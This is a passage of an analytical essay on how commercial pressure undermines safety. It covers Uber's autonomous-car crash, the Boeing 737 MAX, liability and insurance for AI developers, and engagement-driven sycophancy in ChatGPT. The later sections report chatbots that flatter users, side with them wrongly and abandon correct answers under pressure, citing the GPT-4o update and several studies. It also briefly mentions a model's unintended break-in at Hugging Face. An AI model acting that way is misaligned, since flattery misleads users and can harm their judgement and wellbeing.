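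According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, removing the second driver helped Uber double the miles it could log with a single pair of drivers. The blogger questions whether this made sense long term. Safety drivers are easier to find than test cars, so a well-funded company could have hired more. Cutting to one driver per car would add miles only for the few weeks before new drivers were ready. The blogger takes this as a sign that Uber was hurrying because of the demonstration. That inference is reasonable, but it is not a finding by investigators.

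The employees were right to worry. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, an effect called automation complacency. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

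The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, so the head of operations managed safety without any experience in doing so. Uber rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators. Yet in less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, so replacing this one operator would not have removed the danger.

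### A million dollars per aircraft

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul airliner with more efficient engines. The following summer, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, turned to Airbus for a large order. In response, Boeing set aside the idea of a completely new aircraft and developed the 737 MAX by fitting new engines to the 737, a 1960s design.

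Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed less than five months later, killing 157. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure then spent 18 months investigating how Boeing had developed the aircraft. The first of the five main factors it identified was production pressure, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), connects that pressure to competition with the A320neo.

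Boeing's main selling point for the 737 MAX was that pilots who already flew the 737 could switch to it after a short computer course. Simulator training would have cost airlines money and taken pilots off the schedule. In a 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so that requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million.

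The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some manoeuvres, this made the nose tend to rise more than on earlier models. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

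Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, and this affected how it described MCAS. At a meeting in 2013, employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. By then, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful. It could move the tail's horizontal surface 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. In 2022, a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of defrauding Boeing's customers.

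Boeing assumed, as federal guidance allowed, that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would recognise and correct a malfunction within four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Business Jet Traveler lists production pressure and such assumptions about response times among the committee's main criticisms.

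The evidence that commercial pressure shaped what Boeing told pilots is strong, but the evidence that it shaped the decision to rely on one sensor is weaker. Indonesia's accident investigators attributed that decision to mistaken assumptions about how crews would respond. Competition was not among the nine contributing factors listed in their report on the Lion Air crash, which included a badly calibrated replacement sensor and gaps in the maintenance log. Republicans on the House committee called the committee's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Southwest contract and the notes of the 2013 meeting are evidence regardless of who published them.

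The grounding of the MAX later cost Boeing more than $20 billion. With only the $150 million to gain, the gamble would have been worthwhile if the chance of such a loss was below 0.75 percent. Boeing also feared losing orders to Airbus, so the true threshold was higher. But its managers probably never weighed the gain against the risk, because they believed that pilots could handle a failure. In the release model of Choi and colleagues, firms know the odds of the risks they take, whereas the pressure at Boeing seems to have worked partly by discouraging people from finding out the odds.

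### Who could object

At both companies, an outside threat became an internal target that managers could easily measure. Uber's self-driving unit needed more miles and fewer interventions, and Boeing needed to avoid simulator training for pilots. Safety measures such as a second operator or a full explanation of MCAS made these targets harder to meet, and their benefit, preventing accidents, does not appear in quarterly results. Such measures are likely to survive only if someone with enough power defends them.

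*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes an 890-word email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving unit, sent to executives and lawyers five days before the fatal crash. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that some operators seemed poorly vetted or trained. That rate is much higher than the 37 incidents Uber recorded over 18 months, perhaps because Uber's figure covered only cars in autonomous mode. Five days is too short to show that executives ignored him, but he had no authority to stop the cars himself.

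Kelley's managers sent him home on the day he fell ill. The safety manager, who Kelley says had accused the operators of faking their symptoms, then rode in the car himself and took the operators off that route until engineers fixed the braking. But Uber fired Kelley about a month later. Kelley believes it was because he had complained, while Uber says he ran a stop sign and failed to report it.

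Business Insider also obtained an internal survey from October 2018 in which 82 percent of the unit's staff said they could report safety concerns without retaliation and 4 percent disagreed. The survey came after the crash, when managers had strong reason to welcome warnings. In a unit of 1,100, 4 percent is about 44 people, and they may include some of those with the most to report.

Executives disputed the reporting on the unit's culture. In Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Eric Meyhofer, the unit's head, suggested that journalists had relied on people who no longer worked there. Business Insider replied that it had interviewed half a dozen people who were employees on the day of the crash and had checked their accounts against emails and other documents. Khosrowshahi said the article did not give a true picture, but admitted, "We have screwed up."

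Investor pressure continued after the crash. Minutes of an internal meeting record an instruction to the unit's leaders "to demonstrate something very publicly in 2019", the year Uber planned to sell shares to the public. One insider speculated that Khosrowshahi was reluctant to replace the unit's managers because doing so might worry investors, who saw self-driving technology as part of the company's value. If so, investor pressure can both encourage the haste that leads to an accident and protect the managers responsible for it.

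At Boeing, an engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another proposed a system for checking airspeed readings, and later said managers had rejected it because of its cost and the training it might require. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee concluded that Boeing dismissed concerns about MCAS or addressed them inadequately. The FAA also relied on some Boeing employees to check the aircraft on its behalf, although their careers depended on Boeing. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of those who responded reported undue pressure.

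Both cases are known because they ended badly, so these warnings alone do not show that Uber and Boeing ignored criticism more than other companies do. But companies can give people who object more power without waiting for the market to change. After its crash, Uber created a separate safety department and allowed any employee to ask for testing to be stopped.

### Do these cases show a normalisation of deviance?

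The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it and decided that the safety margin was still adequate. Each safe return made further damage seem more ordinary. Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe, but had gradually come to accept more damage.

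The idea therefore applies only when warning signs recur without causing disaster and people come to see them as normal. It fits the routine damage to Uber's cars fairly well, and it may also fit the operator, who had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied similar reasoning to the company, writing that Uber had removed the second person partly because "everything was going so well". That is hard to reconcile with reports that the cars could barely go 13 miles without help. If those reports are right, it looks more like Uber deliberately traded safety for mileage.

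Boeing is a worse fit, although Barkett and colleagues group the MAX with *Challenger*. MCAS was new, so engineers had no long series of harmless malfunctions to get used to. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. Unlike the *Challenger* engineers, who had stopped seeing a danger, it was knowingly accepting one for a limited time.

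If standards have drifted, an outsider who still applies the original standard can help. If managers have knowingly sacrificed safety to meet a target, an outsider also needs the power to block the decision or change the target, because a warning would only tell the managers what they already know.

### Equity, deadlines and dissent at AI developers

AI researchers usually have more bargaining power than Uber's operators had, because rival companies want to hire them. The claim that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without its August 2026 pause depends on this. But many AI researchers own shares in their employer, to a much greater extent than salaried Boeing engineers do, so a delay that loses the company customers may reduce their own savings.

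In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman while employees were waiting to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The share sale may have influenced them, but many may have trusted Altman or thought that the board had behaved badly, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how much the money mattered.

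Companies can also use shares to discourage former employees from speaking out. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares were worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it dropped the terms after the report. Such an agreement also affects current employees, because they could lose more money by resigning in protest.

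There is less evidence about launch targets. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. One source told the paper that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. As with "Dara's ride", the account comes from insiders, and no public investigation has examined the records behind it.

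A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars developers of frontier AI models from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the most serious risks, if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An accident like either 737 MAX crash would meet that threshold, but the danger Miller warned about in Uber's test cars would not.

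## Who pays when a released system does harm

Boeing was large enough to survive the cost of the 737 MAX's grounding. A smaller company would have gone bankrupt before covering it and left the rest of the loss to airlines, victims' families and taxpayers. A company that expects bankruptcy to limit what it pays has less reason to prevent an accident.

Suppose a $30 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, it would prevent $50 million of harm (0.5 percent of $10 billion), so society gains if the developer buys it. But a developer with only $2 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders it to pay. The safeguard is therefore worth only $10 million to its owners (0.5 percent of $2 billion), which is $20 million less than it costs. The developer would need at least $6 billion in assets for the safeguard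 to be worth its cost to them.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. The prospect of being sued therefore doesn't fully deter it. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and also take up risky activities they should avoid altogether. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

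The largest AI developers are worth far more than $2 billion, so it would take a bigger disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, to cause more harm than they could pay for. However, much of their value comes from expected future sales, which a disaster could wipe out before its victims got to court. Start-ups and most adopters would run out of money much sooner. They may also have a competitive advantage, because a company with little to lose can skip the $30 million safeguard and undercut a richer rival that buys it.

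The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers proper. Suppose the developer owns $4 billion and courts consider the safeguard proper care. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected payments from $40 million to $20 million, which is less than its $30 million price, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the safeguard reduces expected payments from $40 million to nothing, so the developer buys it.

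One drawback of negligence is that a careful company pays nothing for the risk that remains. Even with the safeguard, the expected harm is $50 million. If the product brings in $40 million and is worth no more to customers than they pay for it, society would be better off without it. The developer still releases it, because the developer makes $10 million after paying for the safeguard. Courts also have to know what proper care is, which is hard when developers change their testing methods every few months.

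Compulsory insurance could solve both problems. If the insurer charged the expected cost of the harm, the premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and $50 million with it, so the developer would spend $30 million on the safeguard to save $50 million. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the safeguard is in place. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance, because its own $2 billion is no longer at stake. Shavell notes that insurers can verify equipment more easily than behaviour. An insurer could confirm that a developer has installed a monitoring system, for example, but would struggle to find out whether anyone responds to its alarms.

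A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. In the example, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that the developer would never have to bear. A government could instead require companies to have a minimum amount of assets before they operate, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) warns that this may shut out companies that ought to take part. A developer that could easily afford the expected harm of $50 million would still need $10 billion in assets to enter the market, which would leave AI to a few very large companies.

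### How much should a developer pay?

Even if every company could pay for all the harm it causes, requiring it to do so could deter releases that would benefit society, because the company doesn't receive all the benefit. Suppose a safe product earns its developer $100 million and is worth another $300 million to customers beyond what they pay, while an unsafe one does $10 billion of damage. If the chance that the product is unsafe is 2 percent, releasing it is worth $192 million to society on average (98 percent of $400 million, minus 2 percent of $10 billion). But a developer that had to pay for all the damage would expect to lose $102 million, so it would not release the product.

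Choi and colleagues show that the right liability is

L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers, both measured relative to the profit from a safe product. With λ as the chance that the product is unsafe, a firm with one chance to release it does so if (1 − λ) is greater than λL. Society wants it to if (1 − λ)(1 + C) is greater than λD. The two conditions are the same when L equals D/(1 + C). In the example, C is 3 and D is 100, so L is 25, or $2.5 billion. The developer then releases the product if the risk is below 3.8 percent, as society would want. With full liability, it would refuse any risk above 1 percent.

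The formula works for the decision to release but not for spending on safety, because Choi and colleagues treat the risk as fixed. A developer liable for $2.5 billion would again refuse the $30 million safeguard, because buying it would save only $12.5 million. Full liability would make the developer buy the safeguard but would keep useful products off the market. Regulators would probably do better to combine reduced liability with a safety standard than to look for one liability figure that works for both decisions.

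Liability set by the formula doesn't stop a race between firms either. It makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm can still gain at the other's expense by releasing first. In the earlier example, where the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market and L is 4, both firms rush even if 4 is the right liability, as it is when the harm is 16 times the profit and C is 3. Raising L to about 5.5 would stop them, but a firm without a rival would then hold back some products that society would want early. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing first-mover advantages or, where that isn't possible, regulating releases directly.

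### Developers and the companies they supply

Most AI products involve at least two companies. A travel agency might rent a language model from a developer and use it in a chatbot, which then gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of one developer that supplies several competing adopters. The developer first decides how much safety training to pay for. Each adopter then negotiates a fee for access, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and competes for customers. The adopters bear the cost of accidents, which become rarer with more safety training.

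Competition makes the adopters spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from other agencies, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. With five adopters selling moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to an adopter acting alone as it would be if the adopters coordinated their spending.

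In the same example, though, the adopters still spend slightly less on safety than would be best for the industry and its customers together, and this benchmark leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers directly. Adding competitors can also reduce safety spending, because each adopter sells less and so gains less from lower costs. If doubling the training data halves the accident costs, going from two adopters to five reduces the amount of safety training each aims for by about 17 percent.

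The developer may also spend too little on safety because it receives only part of what the spending saves adopters. Suppose it could make its model safer for $12 million, saving ten adopters $2 million each, or $20 million in total. If each adopter agrees to pay only half of its saving in higher fees, the developer receives $10 million and doesn't make the improvement. Together the adopters would be willing to pay more, but each negotiates separately. If they do the extra training themselves, ten companies pay for work the developer could have done once. Tsoy finds that the developer invests more under a flat subscription than under a fee per token, because it keeps more of the gain.

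A subsidy to the developer would help with this. In the model, a minimum safety standard for either side never reduces total safety training, though a strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Making the developer liable for accidents gives results similar to the main model's, presumably because the two sides can adjust the access fee to account for who pays.

This adjustment protects the public only if the company that ends up with the liability can pay. If a contract moves the liability for a $10 billion disaster from a developer to a travel agency worth $5 million, the agency can pay almost none of it. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way with more training. The finding that competition encourages adopters to spend on safety therefore doesn't apply to disasters large enough to bankrupt them.

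### Insurers retreat

Many adopters may already have insurance for AI accidents without asking for it. Ordinary liability policies often cover such accidents because they don't exclude them, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). If the premium doesn't depend on how carefully a company uses AI, this is the kind of insurance Shavell warned about.

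Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals against claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*).

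Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these forms. Insurance Journal reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that some might prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, expects that many insurers may adopt them. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, argues that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

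An adopter with plenty of assets has to pay for its own accidents if it loses its insurance for AI, so it should become more careful. One with few assets may carry on as before, and its victims will have nobody to collect from. Ideally, insurers would sell separate AI cover at prices that reflect each customer's precautions. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) describes new policies of this kind as mostly narrow, and explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses and fear that those losses could be enormous. Cyber insurance had similar problems at first and improved as insurers gained experience, but AI changes so quickly that records of past accidents may be a poor guide to future ones.

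Developers have trouble finding insurance too. Dey (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. A $300 million payout would cover 3 percent of the losses from a $10 billion disaster. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers lacked the capacity to cover model developers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money in an insurance company of its own. That would give OpenAI an incentive to prevent harm, because its own money would be at risk, but it would not increase the total OpenAI could pay.

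At the time, the companies were worried mainly about copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but many were about patents, copyright and privacy. These cases show that courts can make developers pay large sums. They give developers a reason to be careful about training data, but that care does little to prevent accidents or misuse.

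### Laws that decide who is liable

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

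Europeans can still seek compensation under a revised directive on defective products, which explicitly includes software and is due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes it too hard to prove. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a company that lost money on an AI agent's bad trades would need a different claim.

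The draft SAFE AI Act in the United States would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against people who are not their customers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This rule seems designed for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. It is less clear that the rule would cover a model that did exactly what a criminal asked, so misuse might need a separate rule.

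Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would give both developers and adopters a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, wants states to go further. Its model bill would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm and void any contract that made others pay on their behalf. This would prevent the transfer to the travel agency described above. Its companion bill treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model and lets courts hold developers, distributors and adopters jointly liable. Victims could then collect from a developer what a bankrupt adopter could not pay, but neither bill would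 help them if the developer could not pay either.

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. VentureBeat reported that a 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would do this for developers who disclose how they trained and tested their models, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use the models would keep their usual duties. This makes some sense where the professional can catch a model's mistakes, but it gives the developer less reason to prevent them.

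The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Such a developer would therefore not be liable for critical harms caused by simple negligence, the kind of fault that competition is most likely to produce. The bill would replace the threat of damages with a duty to publish, which would protect the public only if the protocol were good and the developer followed it.

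### Punishing a small accident for the large one it foreshadows

Under any of these rules, victims can't collect money that a company doesn't have, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had the money.

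In the earlier example, a developer with $2 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. It could not pay $8 billion of that, so it ignores an expected loss of $80 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident. If a court would award $800 million in punitive damages for that accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $80 million (10 percent of $800 million), which equals the loss it ignored. A safeguard that halved both risks would now save the developer $51 million, so it would spend the $30 million the safeguard costs.

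Weil also recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, but punitive damages have the advantage of not depending on insurers' willingness to cover a catastrophe. The threat of punitive damages deters a developer who thinks a small accident could come before a catastrophe, even if none does.

A serious difficulty is that the court has to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Experts disagree widely about AI catastrophes, and a jury that put the risk of disaster at 3 percent instead of 1 would triple the award. A single overestimate could ruin a careful company, even though errors in both directions might average out over many cases.

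The award can also exceed what the developer owns. If the chance of the smaller accident were 2 percent instead of 10, the punitive damages would have to be $4 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. The method therefore works best for dangers that usually cause smaller accidents first, and it would do little about a model that behaved well until it caused a disaster.

Developers might also respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. In the example, a filter that stopped every $20 million accident would save the developer $82 million, even if it did nothing about the $10 billion disaster. Hiding the accidents would save just as much. A court could discourage such narrow fixes by awarding lower damages against developers that had taken precautions against the disaster itself, but it would need to be able to judge those precautions. Discouraging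 concealment would require strict rules on reporting accidents and protection for employees who reveal them.

American law would also have to change. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them for risks that a developer took without malice or recklessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the award in the example is 40 times. The Court has sometimes compared an award with the harm that could have resulted, which would favour Weil's approach, but it has never considered a potential harm as large as an AI catastrophe.

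## When revenue depends on users' attention

Lawsuits influence a company slowly, because years can pass between a decision and a verdict. But the company sees usage figures every day, and it has good reason to act on them if it earns money from use or its investors pay for growth. Acting on them can produce a chatbot that flatters people, keeps them talking or does whatever they ask, even if nobody at the company intended this.

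To measure whether people like the product and come back, the company counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, asks users to choose between two answers, and tracks how many return each day. It can then use these results in training, by rewarding the model for answers that people tend to approve of. Before a release, it can also run A/B tests, trying several versions on small groups of users and picking the most popular. Either way, the model ends up with whatever traits raise the scores, including sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people or praise them when an honest answer would serve them better.

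A small change in training can be enough to push a model towards flattery. Suppose a developer scores answers out of 10 for accuracy and for users' approval. A frank reply to someone with a bad business plan gets 8 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval makes up a fifth of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up two-fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training favours it.

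### GPT-4o's launch and its flattering update

OpenAI reportedly rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet its May 2024 launch date. Staff were working through a new testing protocol at the time, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal. One source told Windows Central, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team was less critical, but acknowledged in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* that the schedule was "squeezed" and that the company was rethinking its approach.

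That protocol tested for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A longer test would probably not have shown whether the model flattered people, because OpenAI still had no pre-release test for sycophancy a year later.

By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times article drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, began tracking such figures in 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

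According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had also blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

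The company's standard tests gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users, whereas flattery is an accident risk. In the A/B tests, people seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

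Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. By both accounts, the company went ahead because managers trusted good numbers over a few colleagues' impressions. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

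The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users began to complain almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

Users punished the product within a weekend, but only for the flattery they could see. The version OpenAI restored was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman admitted were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

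Another manager with the same figures might well have released the update too, which points to a structural cause. But OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so commercial pressure did not make such a test impossible. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy test and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good.

### A safer model that people liked less

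GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October. He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers could choose its personality, and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with it. In 2021, before it had a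 mass-market chatbot, OpenAI had banned other companies from using its models for adult content.

The Code Orange is some of the best evidence that the incentive influences managers inside the company. After a change made the product safer, a commercial measure worsened, and managers treated that as urgent. The episode does not show that they undid the change. OpenAI also released an update in October to help the model recognise distress, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o despite protests. By then only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, perhaps 100,000 people as estimated in Fortune (2026), so retiring it cost the company little.

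OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) denies that the company tries to hold people's attention, and says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed. The company also tracks return visits as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits can indicate usefulness, but they can also indicate compulsive use, as with slot machines, and a count of visits does not distinguish between the two.

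In a study with MIT, OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI cautions that such correlations don't establish a cause, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Even so, a company that tries to increase daily use is likely to treat heavy use by some of its most troubled users as a success.

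### Do people prefer to be flattered?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average.

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either flattered or criticised them. Those who got the flattering version rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. But the researchers had told the critical version to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the ratings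 may reflect a dislike of being scolded as well as a liking for flattery.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the agreeable one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, while people who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objective advice.

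In another of their experiments, 1,364 people were assigned to use one of the three chatbots or none for three weeks. Those with the agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. An A/B test that ran for a few days and counted return visits would miss this difference.

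Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective or sycophantic. They first measured how often each version agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how often it answered factual questions correctly after a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Then 398 people either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its advice on emails they had written.

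| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion (%) | Correct after pressure (%) | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8 | 81.9 | Less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary model |
| Ordinary | 71.7 | 59.6 | (basis for comparison) |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5 | 8.7 | No detectable difference from the ordinary model |

These results suggest that developers lose approval if they remove flattery from a model that already has plenty, but gain nothing by adding more. That would explain why sycophancy persists even at companies that don't want it. However, each study had only about 50 users per version, so small gains from extra flattery could have gone unnoticed. An A/B test on a popular chatbot can detect much smaller differences.

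None of these experiments tracked whether people later paid for a chatbot or switched to another, so they show what people like but give only indirect evidence of what earns money. Flattery can put people off once they notice it. In the online discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users said they could no longer trust ChatGPT's opinion of their work, while others valued its support. But many people may not notice the flattery. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

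### Customers who pay for accuracy

One objection is that chatbots don't depend on attention in the way social networks do. OpenAI argues that people subscribe because ChatGPT helps them. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another hour of chatting, but the company pays for the computing. The company needs the customer to renew, and a helpful ten-minute conversation might achieve that as well as a long one.

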